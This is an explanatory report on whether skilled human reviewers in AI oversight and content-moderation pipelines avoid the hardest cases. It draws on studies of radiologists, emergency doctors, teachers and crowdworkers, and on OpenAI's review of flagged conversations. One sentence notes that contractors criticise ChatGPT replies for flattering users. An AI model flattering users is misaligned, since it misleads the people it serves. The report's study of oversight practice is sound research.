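# Who Reviews the Hardest Cases in Human Oversight of AI

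## What counts as a hard case and how cases reach reviewers

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the work people do to check what AI systems produce and what users do with them. While a company builds a model, contractors rate its answers, and other people do red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the model behave badly to find its faults. After release, staff read conversations that software has flagged as dangerous. Social media companies have done similar work for longer, under the name of content moderation. In each setting, a case moves through a review pipeline, the steps by which people or software select it, queue it, judge it, and possibly pass it on or reconsider it on appeal.

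Most cases in such a pipeline are fairly easy, and a mistake on one of them does little harm, so it matters much more who reviews the rest. One worry, the avoidance hypothesis, is that skilled reviewers, who have a reputation to lose and often some say over their own workload, avoid risky cases and leave them to less skilled reviewers. If it is true, a company could employ excellent reviewers, report a high average accuracy and still get its most consequential cases wrong. The mistakes would also spread to classifiers, the programs that sort content into categories. Ofcom's *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), a paper that the UK communications regulator based on discussions with six online services, describes how developers train classifiers on examples that people have already judged. Who reviews the hard cases also matters for scalable oversight, meaning methods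 that let people supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot reliably judge unaided, because somebody still has to choose those people.

No published study appears to have tested the avoidance hypothesis inside an AI laboratory. The closest evidence comes from hospitals, crowdwork platforms and social media companies, and not all of it applies to AI laboratories.

### Difficulty, stakes, contentiousness and distress

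A hard case, strictly speaking, is one on which reviewers often err or disagree. People also call a case hard when a wrong judgment would do a lot of harm, when somebody will attack the decision whichever way it goes, or when the material is distressing to review. These properties can coincide, but a case often has one without the others. A video of a beheading is distressing and a politician's post that plainly breaks a rule is contentious, but both are simple to classify. A sarcastic remark in a dialect the reviewer half understands may be difficult to classify, though hardly anyone suffers if the reviewer misreads it.

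Reviewers avoid each kind of hard case for different reasons, and the harm differs too. If experts avoid only the beheading videos, novices will probably judge those about as well as the experts would, so the avoidance harms the novices' well-being more than the quality of the decisions. The danger to oversight comes from reviewers avoiding cases that are both difficult and high-stakes.

Companies tend to blur this distinction when they use the term. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, lists "hard cases" in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a post on how it handles violent users. The list includes inputs that may or may not be legitimate, sophisticated attempts to evade safeguards, and people who repeatedly try to misuse the service. Repeated misuse need not be difficult to judge.

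Difficulty itself has several causes, and they call for different remedies. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers about annotation, the work of attaching labels or judgments to data. They separate five sources of trouble:

- Error: the annotator did not follow the instructions, often through fatigue or a careless shortcut.
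- Ambiguity: the instructions do not contain enough information to settle the answer.
- Impossibility: the item itself does not contain enough information.
- Subjectivity: the answer depends on the annotator's own values or beliefs.
- Identity: the wrong sort of annotator gave the answer, as when an AI system fills in a survey of human preferences.

A more skilled reviewer clearly helps with error. Skill may also help with ambiguity, if the expert knows how colleagues have settled similar cases. But if a chat log lacks the information needed to tell whether its writer is planning a shooting or drafting a novel, an expert may do no better than a novice. And when the dispute is about values, people may defer more to an expert's answer even if it is no more correct.

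Disagreement is therefore only a rough sign of difficulty. It also misses some hard cases, because reviewers can agree with one another and all be wrong. Harvey and colleagues' interviewees knew this but mostly kept aiming for high agreement, which they felt outsiders expected. Giving the same reviewer the same item twice might separate the causes of disagreement. Answers that change at random are probably errors, while reviewers who consistently disagree with each other probably have different values. Hardly anyone does this check. Harvey and colleagues cite a count that found it reported in 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a large archive of language-technology research.

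### Four meanings of "skilled"

"Skilled", like "hard", is imprecise. It can mean that a reviewer is accurate on the type of case in question, has done the job for a long time, earns more, or has the authority to make binding decisions. Only accuracy on that type of case directly affects how many mistakes the pipeline makes. The other three are easier to observe, so studies and managers tend to use them instead, or use a proxy such as the approval rate, which on a crowdwork platform is the share of a worker's submitted tasks that clients accepted.

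Most pipelines combine these qualities in job titles. A front-line reviewer is the first person to judge a case, and is usually the least paid and least specialized in the pipeline. A specialist reviewer has more expertise or more authority, but not necessarily both, and receives cases that other reviewers escalate or that the company sends directly. In the magazine Futurism, Noor Al-Sibai quoted a 2025 statement in which OpenAI described the people who read chats about harming others as a small team trained on its usage policies and authorized to ban accounts. The quoted statement establishes the team's training and authority, but not how often the team is right.

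Seven of the ten researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed could not regularly use expert annotators, whom they regarded as the gold standard, because of constraints such as cost and time. Less skilled people may therefore review hard cases simply because nobody budgeted for experts. From the outside, this looks as if experts are avoiding hard cases, even though they are not.

### One flagged conversation, from selection to appeal

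Suppose a ChatGPT user spends several evenings describing a shooting, sometimes as fiction and sometimes apparently not. OpenAI says automated systems look for such material first. They include classifiers, reasoning models (language models that work through a problem before answering), lists of blocked terms or sources, and tools that match content against known files. If these systems miss the conversation, it doesn't reach the later stages of the pipeline.

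Ofcom noted in 2023 that a social media classifier with high enough confidence may trigger removal with no human involved. Residual cases are those left for people after software has decided the rest. A deferral is a model's decision to hand a case to a person instead of deciding it. OpenAI's sequence in 2026 is much like the one Ofcom described, though reasoning models work alongside the older classifiers.

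The flagged conversation then waits in a queue. Ofcom notes that a first-come, first-served queue could leave a highly harmful post spreading while moderators clear older, more trivial reports. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, therefore ranks items by how severe the harm might be, how fast they are spreading, and how likely a reviewer is to confirm a violation. Taken by itself, the last criterion puts doubtful cases behind obvious ones, so a hard case may wait longer for review.

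Next, a trained person reads the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any pattern in the user's behavior over time. According to OpenAI, the reviewer may find a violation or a sign that the user could commit violence, send the case on for more detailed human review, dismiss it, or lower its priority. If a violation is serious enough for a ban, the user loses the account and any others they hold.

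Only some cases go on to an in-depth investigation, where staff assess the overall risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. If the danger to others seems imminent and credible, OpenAI notifies the police. It applies these criteria flexibly, because a person planning violence may never mention a target, a weapon or a date to a chatbot.

Appeals come last. A banned user can ask OpenAI to review the decision, but this can only correct mistaken bans. If a reviewer wrongly dismisses a conversation, the user has no reason to complain and the potential victim does not know the conversation exists. On social media, however, the person who reported a post can sometimes challenge a decision to leave it up.

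One real case followed most of this path. According to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), an automated system flagged a user's descriptions of gun violence in June 2025. About a dozen OpenAI employees debated what to do, and some urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police. The leaders decided not to, and the company banned the account. OpenAI later said the activity had not met its threshold for alerting police, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. In February 2026 the user became the suspect in a mass shooting that killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written to the town to apologize.

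The stakes were very high, and the case reached the people with the most authority in the company. A bad outcome from a consequential judgment is therefore not by itself evidence of avoidance. But the public knows about this case only because of what followed. It doesn't hear about cases that a front-line reviewer closed in a minute, and the published figures do not help much. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company gave no baseline for that number. Outsiders would need to know how many conversations the software flagged and how many of those stopped at each stage.

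The same conversation might also reach reviewers with different jobs. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported that OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to read and rate real ChatGPT conversations to improve the chatbot's answers. The contractors do not see usernames. They criticize replies, for example for flattering the user, so a conversation that is hard for a safety investigator may be ordinary for them.

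### Choice, assignment and escalation

A reviewer can choose a case, be assigned it by a person or a system, or receive it when a colleague escalates it. How reviewers avoid hard cases differs among these three routes.

Researchers who study business processes have catalogued ways of distributing work. *Workflow Resource Patterns*, by Russell, van der Aalst and colleagues, set out to correct the field's neglect of the people and machines that do the work. *Workflow Resource Patterns Support*, the software company TIBCO's documentation of the same patterns, defines "selection autonomy" as a worker's ability to choose an item based on its characteristics and their own preferences. The catalogue lists control over the order of the queue separately, so a company can rank every case by severity and still let reviewers skip the top one.

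In a shared queue, reviewers have selection autonomy, meaning they can choose cases from a common pool. Their choice of which cases to take, delay or skip is called task selection. Emergency doctors who pick their next patient from a common list have this freedom, and so do volunteer moderators on Reddit. It gives reviewers the most direct way to avoid hard cases, because they can take a different case without having to refuse one.

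When cases are assigned to reviewers, a contract, a manager or matching software determines who gets each one. According to the Trust & Safety Professional Association's *Setting Up Content Moderation Teams*, outside vendors usually handle large volumes of cases under well-defined procedures, while employees with specialist knowledge investigate high-risk cases, which number in the tens or hundreds instead of thousands. Privacy rules are another reason to give some cases to employees. A vendor's staff may be able to judge one reported message but lack the access to search a suspected child abuser's inbox.

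This appears to be the reverse of the avoidance hypothesis, since the riskiest work goes to the company's own experts. But the rule applies only once a case has been recognized as high-risk, often by a classifier or a front-line reviewer. TSPA also suggests that in-house contractors, typically on terms of six or twelve months, may be the best fit for new policies that are still changing. Unsettled rules are a main source of ambiguity, so companies may be deliberately giving some of the most difficult cases to people with short tenure. TSPA's page is guidance and has no data on how often companies follow it.

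In escalation, a front-line reviewer passes a case to a specialist reviewer. The workflow catalogue uses the word differently, to mean a system redirecting stalled work to whoever can finish it sooner. Escalation depends on front-line reviewers noticing that a case is beyond them and being willing to admit it. It also lets less skilled reviewers avoid cases that look dangerous by sending them up. Cases can also move down. The catalogue includes "delegation", in which a worker passes on an item they have received but not yet started. A senior reviewer with that power can avoid an assigned case almost as easily as one in a shared queue.

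### The avoidance hypothesis as two claims

The hypothesis is usually stated as a combination of two claims, either of which could be true without the other. A "risky" case here is one that could have bad consequences for the reviewer, usually because it is contentious or high-stakes.

1. Skilled reviewers take fewer risky cases than chance would give them.
2. Less skilled reviewers decide those cases, instead of the cases being delayed or dropped.

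Testing claim 1 requires a baseline, which is the number of risky cases an expert would get by chance. If 10 cases in 100 are risky and an expert takes 50 at random, the expert will get five risky ones on average. The expert will get two or fewer about 5% of the time, so a single batch proves very little and a study needs many. The baseline must also count only cases the expert could have taken. An expert who works mornings, or reads only English, may see few risky cases without avoiding any. If a rule assigned the cases, a shortfall reflects the rule and is little evidence of what experts would choose.

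Claim 2 is easy to overlook. A case that an expert passes over may sit in the queue until it no longer matters, or someone may close it unread. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. Hiring would ease this lack of capacity, but changing how the company praises or blames its experts might do nothing.

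Risky cases form a backlog if only claim 1 holds. If only claim 2 holds, novices are deciding them for some other reason, most likely money.

### A worked example with 100 cases

The loss from avoidance would depend on the mix of cases, the reviewers' error rates and the loss from each error. In an invented example, there are 90 routine cases, where an error causes a loss of 1, and 10 hard cases, where an error causes a loss of 20. An expert and a novice each review 50 cases. The expert errs on 2% of routine cases and 15% of hard ones, while the novice errs on 4% and 40%. The expected loss is the number of cases of each kind a reviewer takes, times that reviewer's error rate, times the loss per error, added up over both kinds of case and both reviewers.

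| Who takes the hard cases | Expert's expected loss | Novice's expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert takes all 10 | 0.8 + 30 = 30.8 | 2.0 | 32.8 |
| Five each | 0.9 + 15 = 15.9 | 1.8 + 40 = 41.8 | 57.7 |
| Novice takes all 10 | 1.0 | 1.6 + 80 = 81.6 | 82.6 |

When the expert avoids every hard case, the loss is two and a half times what it is when the expert takes them all, but overall accuracy falls only from 95.7% to 93.4%. Individual accuracy scores are misleading. When the expert takes all the hard cases, the expert is right 95.4% of the time and the novice, who has only routine work, is right 96% of the time. A manager who ranked the two by raw accuracy would put the novice first, giving the expert a good reason to start avoiding hard cases.

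Each time the expert takes a hard case from the novice and gives back a routine one, the swap gains 20 × (0.40 − 0.15) = 5 on the hard case and loses 1 × (0.04 − 0.02) = 0.02 on the routine one, for a net gain of 4.98. The gain is large because the expert's advantage is 25 percentage points on hard cases and only 2 on routine ones.

Suppose the expert's advantage were 2 percentage points on both routine and hard cases, so that the expert erred on 38% of hard cases. The loss would then be 78.8 if the expert took all the hard cases and 82.6 if the novice did, so avoidance would hardly matter. The small gain comes from the higher stakes of hard cases. If all errors were equally serious, an equal advantage would make the allocation irrelevant, and a smaller advantage on hard cases would make it better to keep the expert on routine work. With stakes of 20 to 1, the expert should take the hard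 cases as long as the advantage there exceeds a tenth of a percentage point.

It can also fall below that. If both reviewers err on 40% of the hard cases, perhaps because the chat logs lack the information needed to settle them, the expert does slightly more good on routine work. If long service has made the expert overconfident, and they err on 45% of the hard cases, giving them all ten raises the loss to 92.8.

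Another option is to leave the hard cases undecided. If inaction is wrong in half of the ten cases, the total harm is 100, compared with 80 if the novice decides them. Leaving them undecided does less harm than letting the novice decide if inaction is wrong in fewer than 40% of them.

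## Skilled reviewers choosing from a shared queue

Reviewers who can pick their own cases may avoid hard ones because they take longer and often pay no better. Hospitals are a good place to study this because their software records who took each case, when, and often what else was waiting.

Radiology, the reading of medical scans, is the closest match. A radiologist works from an on-screen list that shows each scan's type and urgency. The radiologist opens a scan, studies it, writes a judgment and moves on. Someone who reviews flagged ChatGPT conversations does much the same.

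Reading scans differs from reviewing flagged conversations in several ways. Everyone choosing from the list is a qualified doctor, so there are no front-line reviewers to take the cases that experts leave. Hospitals expect a report on every scan, whereas a reviewer can close a flagged conversation after a glance. The type of scan is also a fair guide to how long it will take to read. A classifier's flag is probably a much poorer guide to how hard a conversation will be to judge, and reviewers cannot avoid hard cases that they cannot identify in advance. Scans are rarely contentious in the way that a politician's banned post is, so these studies mostly concern effort and pay. Researchers have studied avoidance driven by fear of blame separately, among surgeons.

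### Radiologists who reorder their own lists

Ibanez, Clark and colleagues (2018), in *Discretionary Task Ordering*, analyzed 2.4 million readings by radiologists who each had their own queue. The doctors could take the first case or choose another. They tended to prioritize cases they could expect to finish quickly and cases similar to the one they had just read. The more experience they had, the more often they departed from the queue's order.

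Doctors who often depart from the queue order might be slow for other reasons, so comparing them with colleagues who follow it would reveal little about the effect of departing. But cases were assigned to the queues at random, so chance determined whether a shorter or more similar case was waiting behind the first one. This affected whether a doctor departed from the order, but there was no obvious reason for it to affect how long the chosen case took. Ibanez and colleagues could therefore use it to estimate the effect of the departure itself, using a method economists call instrumental variables.

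Departing from the order made the doctors slower. The estimates in the paper's online appendix imply that a doctor at the start of their career took about 8% longer to read an out-of-order case than a similar case taken in turn. The slowdown was about 14% when the doctor picked the case they could expect to finish fastest, and about 5% when the case resembled the previous one. When similar cases happened to follow one another in the queue, doctors read them about 1% faster, so repetition helps a little, but not enough to make up for the time spent looking for similar cases. The slowdown shrank with practice, but at the estimated rate a doctor would need to read more than 200,000 cases before it disappeared.

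Only the finding about experience bears on the avoidance hypothesis, because it suggests that senior people make more use of whatever freedom they have. But a skipped case stayed in the same doctor's queue, so the study shows that doctors postponed long cases, not that they left them to anyone less skilled. The study also measures length, which is only loosely related to difficulty, since a scan with hundreds of images may be tedious to read but perfectly clear.

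### Emergency doctors and easy patients

In a shared queue, one doctor may take a patient another has passed over. In *Task Selection and Workload*, KC, Staats and colleagues (2017) studied an emergency department on the East Coast of the United States. A triage nurse graded each new patient and added them to a common queue, from which any doctor on duty could choose. The draft covers two years and more than 90,000 visits. The researchers classed the least seriously ill patients, 18% of the total, as the easy ones.

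Doctors were caring for about four patients each on average. With each additional patient, the odds that the next one they picked would be easy rose by 18%. By that estimate, a doctor who picks an easy patient 18% of the time when caring for two patients would do so about 30% of the time when caring for six.

Choosing easy patients looks efficient in the short run, because at an average workload an easy patient needed a little over half as much of the doctor's time in the department as a more seriously ill one. To examine the long run, KC and colleagues split the doctors in half by how strongly a heavy workload pushed them toward easy patients. The half with the stronger tendency took 5.6% longer per patient, adjusted for difficulty, and generated about 6% less billable work per patient. This compares two groups of doctors, though, so the difference may arise because slower doctors choose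 easy patients when they get busy.

The version published in 2020 uses six years of data and a better test. Doctors who favored easy patients appeared to get through more work per shift, but less after an adjustment for complexity. Treating easy patients was also associated with less improvement in speed over time than treating hard ones. If the same is true of reviewers, experts who avoid hard cases may gradually lose their expertise in them.

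Francesca Gino, one of the co-authors, has been accused of data fraud in other papers, which she denies. Staats wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators record who handled what, that she had no part in collecting or analyzing the hospital data. She was responsible for the laboratory experiment, and the other three authors say they never had its raw data. The experiment is the paper's evidence on why people choose easy tasks. The paper's explanation for that choice also changed between versions, from the pleasure of finishing something to fatigue and a sense of progress, so the hospital results are much safer to rely on.

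When busy doctors passed over sicker patients, another emergency doctor presumably treated them, probably one with fewer patients at that moment. Workload therefore moves hard cases toward less busy doctors, who may be more or less skilled than the ones who passed them over.

*Association of Clinical Characteristics With Variation in Emergency Physician Preferences for Patients* (Chang and Obermeyer, 2020) comes closest to testing whether seniority matters. It covers 294,915 visits to an academic hospital's emergency department between 2010 and 2015. The department's 62 senior doctors chose their own patients and had no financial reason to prefer one over another. They still differed in whom they chose. When the doctors were ranked by how urgent their patients were, the odds of seeing a patient in the two most urgent categories were 1.3 times as high in the top fifth as in the bottom fifth.

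These preferences did not vary with the doctors' years of practice since training (under five, five to nine, or ten or more). This is direct evidence against the claim that skilled people take fewer hard cases, at least in one hospital and for one meaning of "skilled". The claim that less skilled people end up with those cases remains untested, because Chang and Obermeyer studied only the senior doctors' choices and not those of the trainees and physician assistants who also worked in the department.

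Time within a shift mattered much more than seniority. The odds that a doctor's patient was in one of the two most urgent categories fell by half from the start of a shift to the end. Doctors may have been tired, or wanted to go home on time without handing over a complicated case. The next doctor to take such a patient was probably fresher, so the delay is not obviously bad for the patient.

Chang and Obermeyer also looked at the hours after midnight, when a single doctor had to see everyone. The differences between doctors were no longer statistically significant, as expected if doctors choosing their patients had caused those differences. But there were only about a sixth as many overnight visits, so the test could easily have missed differences as large as the daytime ones.

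The most useful result for managers came from ranking the doctors by how much their care cost. Adjusting for the kinds of patients each doctor had preferred moved 48 of the 62 into a different fifth of the ranking. Ranking reviewers by raw accuracy has the same weakness, because it ignores the kinds of cases each reviewer prefers.

### Pay and the common pool of scans

The emergency doctors in Chang and Obermeyer's study were not paid per case, but remote radiologists often are. In *Negative externality on service level across priority classes*, Lagzi, Quiroga and colleagues (2023) studied a platform on which radiologists working from home choose scans from a common pool and earn a set amount for each. In the data, 115 radiologists read more than 2.1 million scans from 62 hospitals. Radiology Business dates the data to 2014 to 2017, before AI tools were common in radiology.

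The platform expresses pay in relative value units. The US government sets the number of units for each procedure and valued each unit at $33.59 in 2022. The units do not match effort very well, so some scans pay much more than others for the same work. According to West Virginia University, where Quiroga teaches, radiologists often took well-paid, low-priority scans while higher-priority scans that paid less were waiting.

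Hospitals sorted the scans into four priority classes. "Hyperacute" meant that the patient's life was in danger. "Stat", which made up almost two-thirds of the data, covered acute conditions that were not life-threatening. "Expedited" scans were no more urgent medically than "routine" ones, but the hospital wanted them soon for a practical reason, such as needing the result before it could send a patient home and free up a bed. The expedited class had the highest share of delayed scans, and some of the delays were long.

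Quiroga stresses that the radiologists were not neglecting medically urgent scans. They seem to have followed the labels that mattered most to patients more strictly than the one that mattered mainly to the hospital. This is some evidence against the avoidance hypothesis, because these skilled workers did not pass over the highest-stakes cases for better pay. But they could see the stakes on the label, whereas a reviewer choosing among flagged conversations may have only the classifier's guess.

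Again, there is no sign that hard cases passed to less skilled people. The harm was delay, and the radiologists who eventually read the unattractive scans came from the same pool. The best radiologists may have taken the well-paid scans and left the rest to weaker colleagues, but testing this would require comparing the radiologists' accuracy, and the reported results concern pay, priority and waiting time. The scans they avoided were also poorly paid for the effort involved, not necessarily difficult to interpret.

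### Hiding, assigning and ordering cases

Quiroga thinks that recalculating the bad pay rates would cost too much, so he suggests hiding some of the work instead. When expedited scans are close to their deadlines, the platform could temporarily remove from view some well-paid routine scans with plenty of time left. Quiroga calls this "essentially costless", which may be true for the platform, but radiologists would lose access to some of their best-paid work without being told. The proposal also depends on each scan's pay and deadline, which the platform already has, whereas a company that wanted its experts to take the hardest conversations would first have to identify them.

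Texas Children's Hospital went further and took away much of the choice, after complaints that some of its neuroradiologists preferred quick scans and left the rest to others (McKee, 2021, *Automated Assignment Tool May Make Radiologists’ Workloads More Equitable*). During weekday working hours, software assigned non-urgent scans to individual radiologists every three minutes. Urgent scans stayed in the common pool for whoever had spare capacity.

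The average wait for an urgent result fell from 83 minutes in early 2020 to 59 minutes in early 2021, while the wait for non-urgent results hardly changed, going from 142 to 144 minutes. The spread in hourly output between radiologists narrowed by about a quarter. Radiologists read 91% of the scans assigned to them. These numbers are encouraging, but they compare two periods without a control group, and the COVID-19 pandemic began during the first. The hospital also collected data on errors, which matter more than speed for hard cases, but McKee doesn't report the results. Andrew Sher, who helped run the project, advised other hospitals not to force radiologists to read scans they are uncomfortable with. That is sensible for patients, but it gives radiologists who want to avoid hard scans an acceptable excuse.

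Ordering the queue is a milder remedy. *When AI Is Not Enough* (2025) proposes a rule for scheduling radiologists when an AI system has already made a first diagnosis. A radiologist who starts from a wrong diagnosis tends to be drawn toward it, an effect psychologists call anchoring, and needs more time to overturn it. The rule prioritizes groups of patients with that extra time factored in, and it limits waiting times so that patients cleared by the AI do not wait indefinitely. In numerical simulations, the rule did better than a widely used alternative.

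However, unlike simulated radiologists, the real ones in Ibanez and colleagues' data often departed from the schedule, and the most experienced did so most often. To keep experts from skipping hard cases, a company would have to enforce the assigned order, or at least record each departure from it.

### Senior teachers and easier classes

Senior staff may also get easier work because managers assign it to them. The best evidence comes from schools. Kalogrides, Loeb and Béteille (2013), in *Systematic Sorting*, examined how schools in Miami-Dade County, Florida, matched teachers with pupils between 2003 and 2011. They compared teachers only with colleagues in the same school, grade and year. Experienced teachers often move to schools with higher-achieving pupils, and this comparison kept those moves from distorting the result.

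Teachers with 10 to 20 years of experience had classes whose math scores from the previous year were 0.10 to 0.20 standard deviations higher than those of first-year teachers' classes. Class averages within the same school and grade had a standard deviation of 0.60, so the gap was a sixth to a third of the usual spread. The previous year's scores did not differ clearly between classes taught by teachers with two to seven years of experience and those taught by first-year teachers.

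Status within the school seems to explain more of this than skill does. More years at the current school predicted higher-achieving classes, but years at other schools in the district had no effect, even though teachers presumably gain skill there too. Teachers who had held leadership positions also got higher-achieving classes. In schools with many senior teachers, the achievement gap between the classes of first-year and fifteenth-year teachers was about 0.20 standard deviations, twice the gap in schools with few senior teachers. In a survey, about 28% of the district's principals said they tried to retain good teachers by rewarding them with the classes they wanted.

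A more innocent explanation is that advanced courses need teachers who have mastered the subject. This may explain some of the pattern in high schools, but the gap also appeared in elementary schools, where different classes in a grade mostly cover the same material.

Of these studies, this one's findings fit the full avoidance hypothesis most closely. Experienced teachers got fewer struggling pupils, and since every class needs a teacher, less experienced teachers got more. New teachers are also less effective on average. But a class with low scores is not a hard case in the strict sense, because nobody makes a judgment about it that could be right or wrong. Kalogrides and colleagues also could not separate what the teachers asked for from what parents and principals wanted. Their main data come from a single district, though they found similar results in Milwaukee and San Francisco.

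*Creating Classes* (Brooks, Domina and colleagues, 2025) used better measures of teachers' skill than years of experience. It used estimates of how much each teacher had improved pupils' scores, along with ratings from classroom observations. In data on about 387,000 fifth graders in North Carolina, the more effective teachers, as well as the more experienced ones, tended to have higher-achieving classes.

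Brooks and colleagues also found that schools varied greatly in how much they grouped pupils by past achievement, and some barely did it. Grouping was more common in schools where more of the teachers had at least six years of experience. The share with three to five years made no difference, possibly because only the most senior teachers have much influence. A school that spreads its pupils evenly has no easy class to give to a favored teacher. A company could likewise hand out cases in mixed batches, which would leave its experts less to choose from.

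Managers can also steer hard work toward experienced staff. In Miami-Dade, senior teachers had much less of an advantage in schools where many pupils had failed the state tests, perhaps because those schools were under pressure to improve. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, found a clearer example in Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where managers chose to give complex cases to experienced legal analysts, who prepare penalties against companies.

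Ferreira and Cermeño León found this in an experiment with 95 analysts and 1,405 cases. Managers assigned cases to some analysts, while an algorithm assigned them to the others, aiming to complete as many cases as possible and spread the work more evenly. The algorithm had data on how complex each case was, but not on how well each analyst wrote or coped with deadlines. Under the algorithm, complex cases no longer tended to go to experienced analysts, and the share of cases finished on time fell by 5 percentage points, from about 40%. Fines and appeals did not change, so the algorithm slowed the work but did not measurably lower the quality of the decisions. The agency had also just hired dozens of temporary analysts, which probably made the managers' personal knowledge of their staff more valuable than usual.

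The different incentives in Miami and Peru may explain the opposite results. Miami principals had little control over salaries, so a pleasant class was one of the few rewards they could offer teachers. The Peruvian managers faced legal deadlines, after which the agency had to drop a case. An AI company might therefore send more of the hard cases to its experts if its managers answer for missed cases, and fewer if it is mainly worried about losing those experts.

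## Approval ratings and task avoidance on crowdwork platforms

On a crowdwork platform, clients post small paid tasks, such as labeling a photo or judging whether a comment is offensive, and workers choose which ones to do. The client then approves or rejects each submission. A worker who gets a hard task wrong may lose future work as well as the pay for that task, because many clients only admit workers with a high approval rate. Workers with good records might therefore avoid hard tasks, leaving them to workers with weaker records.

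Most research on approval ratings and task avoidance concerns Amazon Mechanical Turk, which stopped accepting submissions on September 30, 2026. The evidence is therefore partly out of date, and workers today can give hard tasks to an AI model instead of avoiding them. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* cites a 2023 estimate that up to 46% of the platform's workers were using AI to do their tasks. But clients on other platforms still screen workers by approval rate. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of AI-assisted annotation, recruited only Prolific workers with approval ratings of 95% to 100%.

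### The cost of a rejection

On Mechanical Turk, a client could reject work for any reason and keep it without paying, as McInnis, Cosley and colleagues explain in *Taking a HIT* (2016). The rejection also lowered the worker's approval rate. In *Out the Window* (2019), Castañón, Shnidman and colleagues listed 95%, 98% and 99% as common minimum approval rates for the better-paid tasks, and pointed out that the rate ignores a task's length, pay and difficulty.

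A worker who wants to earn as much as possible should therefore accept a task if

pay × chance of approval > effort + chance of rejection × future income lost.

Effort here means the value of the worker's time, including what they could have earned on another task. The rule would treat a professional's fear of blame the same way as this lost income.

Suppose a task pays 10 cents, the worker values the effort at 5 cents, and each rejection costs the worker $1 in future income. If the chance of approval is 99%, the worker should accept, because the expected pay is 9.9 cents and the expected cost is 6 cents (5 for effort and 1 for the risk of rejection). If a harder task has the same pay and effort but a 90% chance of approval, the expected pay falls to 9 cents and the expected cost rises to 15 cents, so the worker should decline. The client would have to pay about 17 cents to make the harder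 task worthwhile, but 10 cents would be enough if rejections didn't reduce future income.

A more skilled worker might have a 97% chance of approval on the hard task, and so should accept it, expecting 9.7 cents against a cost of 8. If everyone has the same amount to lose, skilled workers take the hard task and less skilled workers decline it, the opposite of what the avoidance hypothesis predicts. To reverse this, a rejection would have to cost the skilled worker more than $1.57 and the less skilled one less than 40 cents. The hypothesis therefore holds only if skilled workers have much more to lose from a rejection, about four times as much in this example.

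### Short and long records

Experienced workers may lose less from each rejection. Suppose clients require an approval rate of 98%, and three workers each have a rate of 98.5%. A newcomer with 197 of 200 tasks approved would drop below 98% after two rejections in a row, a worker with 985 of 1,000 approved after six, and a worker with 98,500 of 100,000 approved after 511.

A rejection lowers the approval rating of a worker with a long record less than that of a newcomer, so experienced workers can risk some tasks they might fail. Newcomers have the strongest reason to be cautious. Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, reported complaints on worker forums that a 99% requirement mostly shuts out new workers instead of bad ones.

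A long record of approved tasks protects a worker's rating only up to a point. Some clients rejected every task in a batch, so a worker who had done several hundred tasks for one of them could lose most of that protection at once. Experienced workers also have more to lose if they fall below the threshold, because they have access to better tasks. Whether they are more or less cautious overall depends on whether this risk outweighs the protection, which can't be determined from the arithmetic alone.

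Workers can also recover from a rejection faster by doing short tasks. At a 98% threshold, a worker needs 49 approvals to make up for one rejection. That takes about eight minutes if each task takes ten seconds, but more than 16 hours if each takes 20 minutes. A worker trying to raise their approval rating therefore has an incentive to choose the shortest and easiest tasks available, however skilled they are.

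### An experiment on approval thresholds

In *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016), Hata, Krishna and colleagues tested how workers respond to a stricter standard. They gave 1,134 Mechanical Turk workers batches of 58 questions, each asking whether a short description, such as "the zebras have stripes", matched part of an image. Three questions in each batch were checks with known answers. A worker's rating was the percentage of the last 30 checks they had answered correctly. If the rating was below a threshold, the system rejected the batch unless the worker had passed all three checks in it.

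The experiment had a two-by-two design. The researchers randomly gave each worker a threshold of 96%, which allowed one mistake in 30 checks, or a much more lenient 70%. Some workers could see their rating and the threshold, while others learned only whether the system had accepted their work. If workers did just enough to get paid, those with the lower threshold should have been less careful, especially when they could see it. But the average ratings were much the same in all four groups:

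| Threshold | Visible to workers | Hidden from workers |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| 70% | 93.6% | 93.3% |

Neither the threshold nor its visibility had a statistically significant effect on accuracy, but they did affect who kept working. Of the 267 workers who could see the 96% threshold, 200 stopped after their rating fell below it. Of the 300 who could see the 70% threshold, almost all carried on even if their rating fell below it, though few can have fallen that low because average ratings were near 94%.

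The workers who left were less accurate, which runs against the avoidance hypothesis. The decision rule also predicts this, because less accurate workers are less likely to be approved. The group that could see the 96% threshold still completed 2,702 batches, slightly more than the 2,630 completed by the same number of workers who couldn't see it. The workers who stayed therefore seem to have made up for those who left, so the work probably shifted toward more accurate people.

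Some of those who left were probably unlucky. Someone who answers 98% of checks correctly in the long run will have made two or more mistakes in the last 30 about 12% of the time. For someone who is right 95% of the time, the figure is 45%.

A more important limitation is that Hata and colleagues varied the threshold but not the difficulty of the questions. Their experiment shows that workers abandon a task when they cannot meet its standard, but not how an accurate worker would respond to questions hard enough to endanger their rating. All the participants also had approval rates of at least 95%, so the experiment excluded workers with poor records, who might have had less to lose.

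### Tasks that workers avoid

Workers' accounts suggest that they avoid long and vague tasks. McInnis and colleagues collected 1,092 comments from 391 American workers about Mechanical Turk's participation agreement. Of these, 437 dealt with rejection, but 303 of those came from two discussion threads specifically about rejected work, so the share is a poor measure of how much rejection worried workers. Workers avoided unfamiliar clients and preferred short, simple tasks with clear standards, partly because a rejection after 25 minutes wastes much more time than one after a minute.

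Such preferences would keep workers away from ambiguous cases, where even careful workers risk rejection. But McInnis and colleagues did not compare comments from more and less skilled workers, so they cannot show who ended up with the vague tasks.

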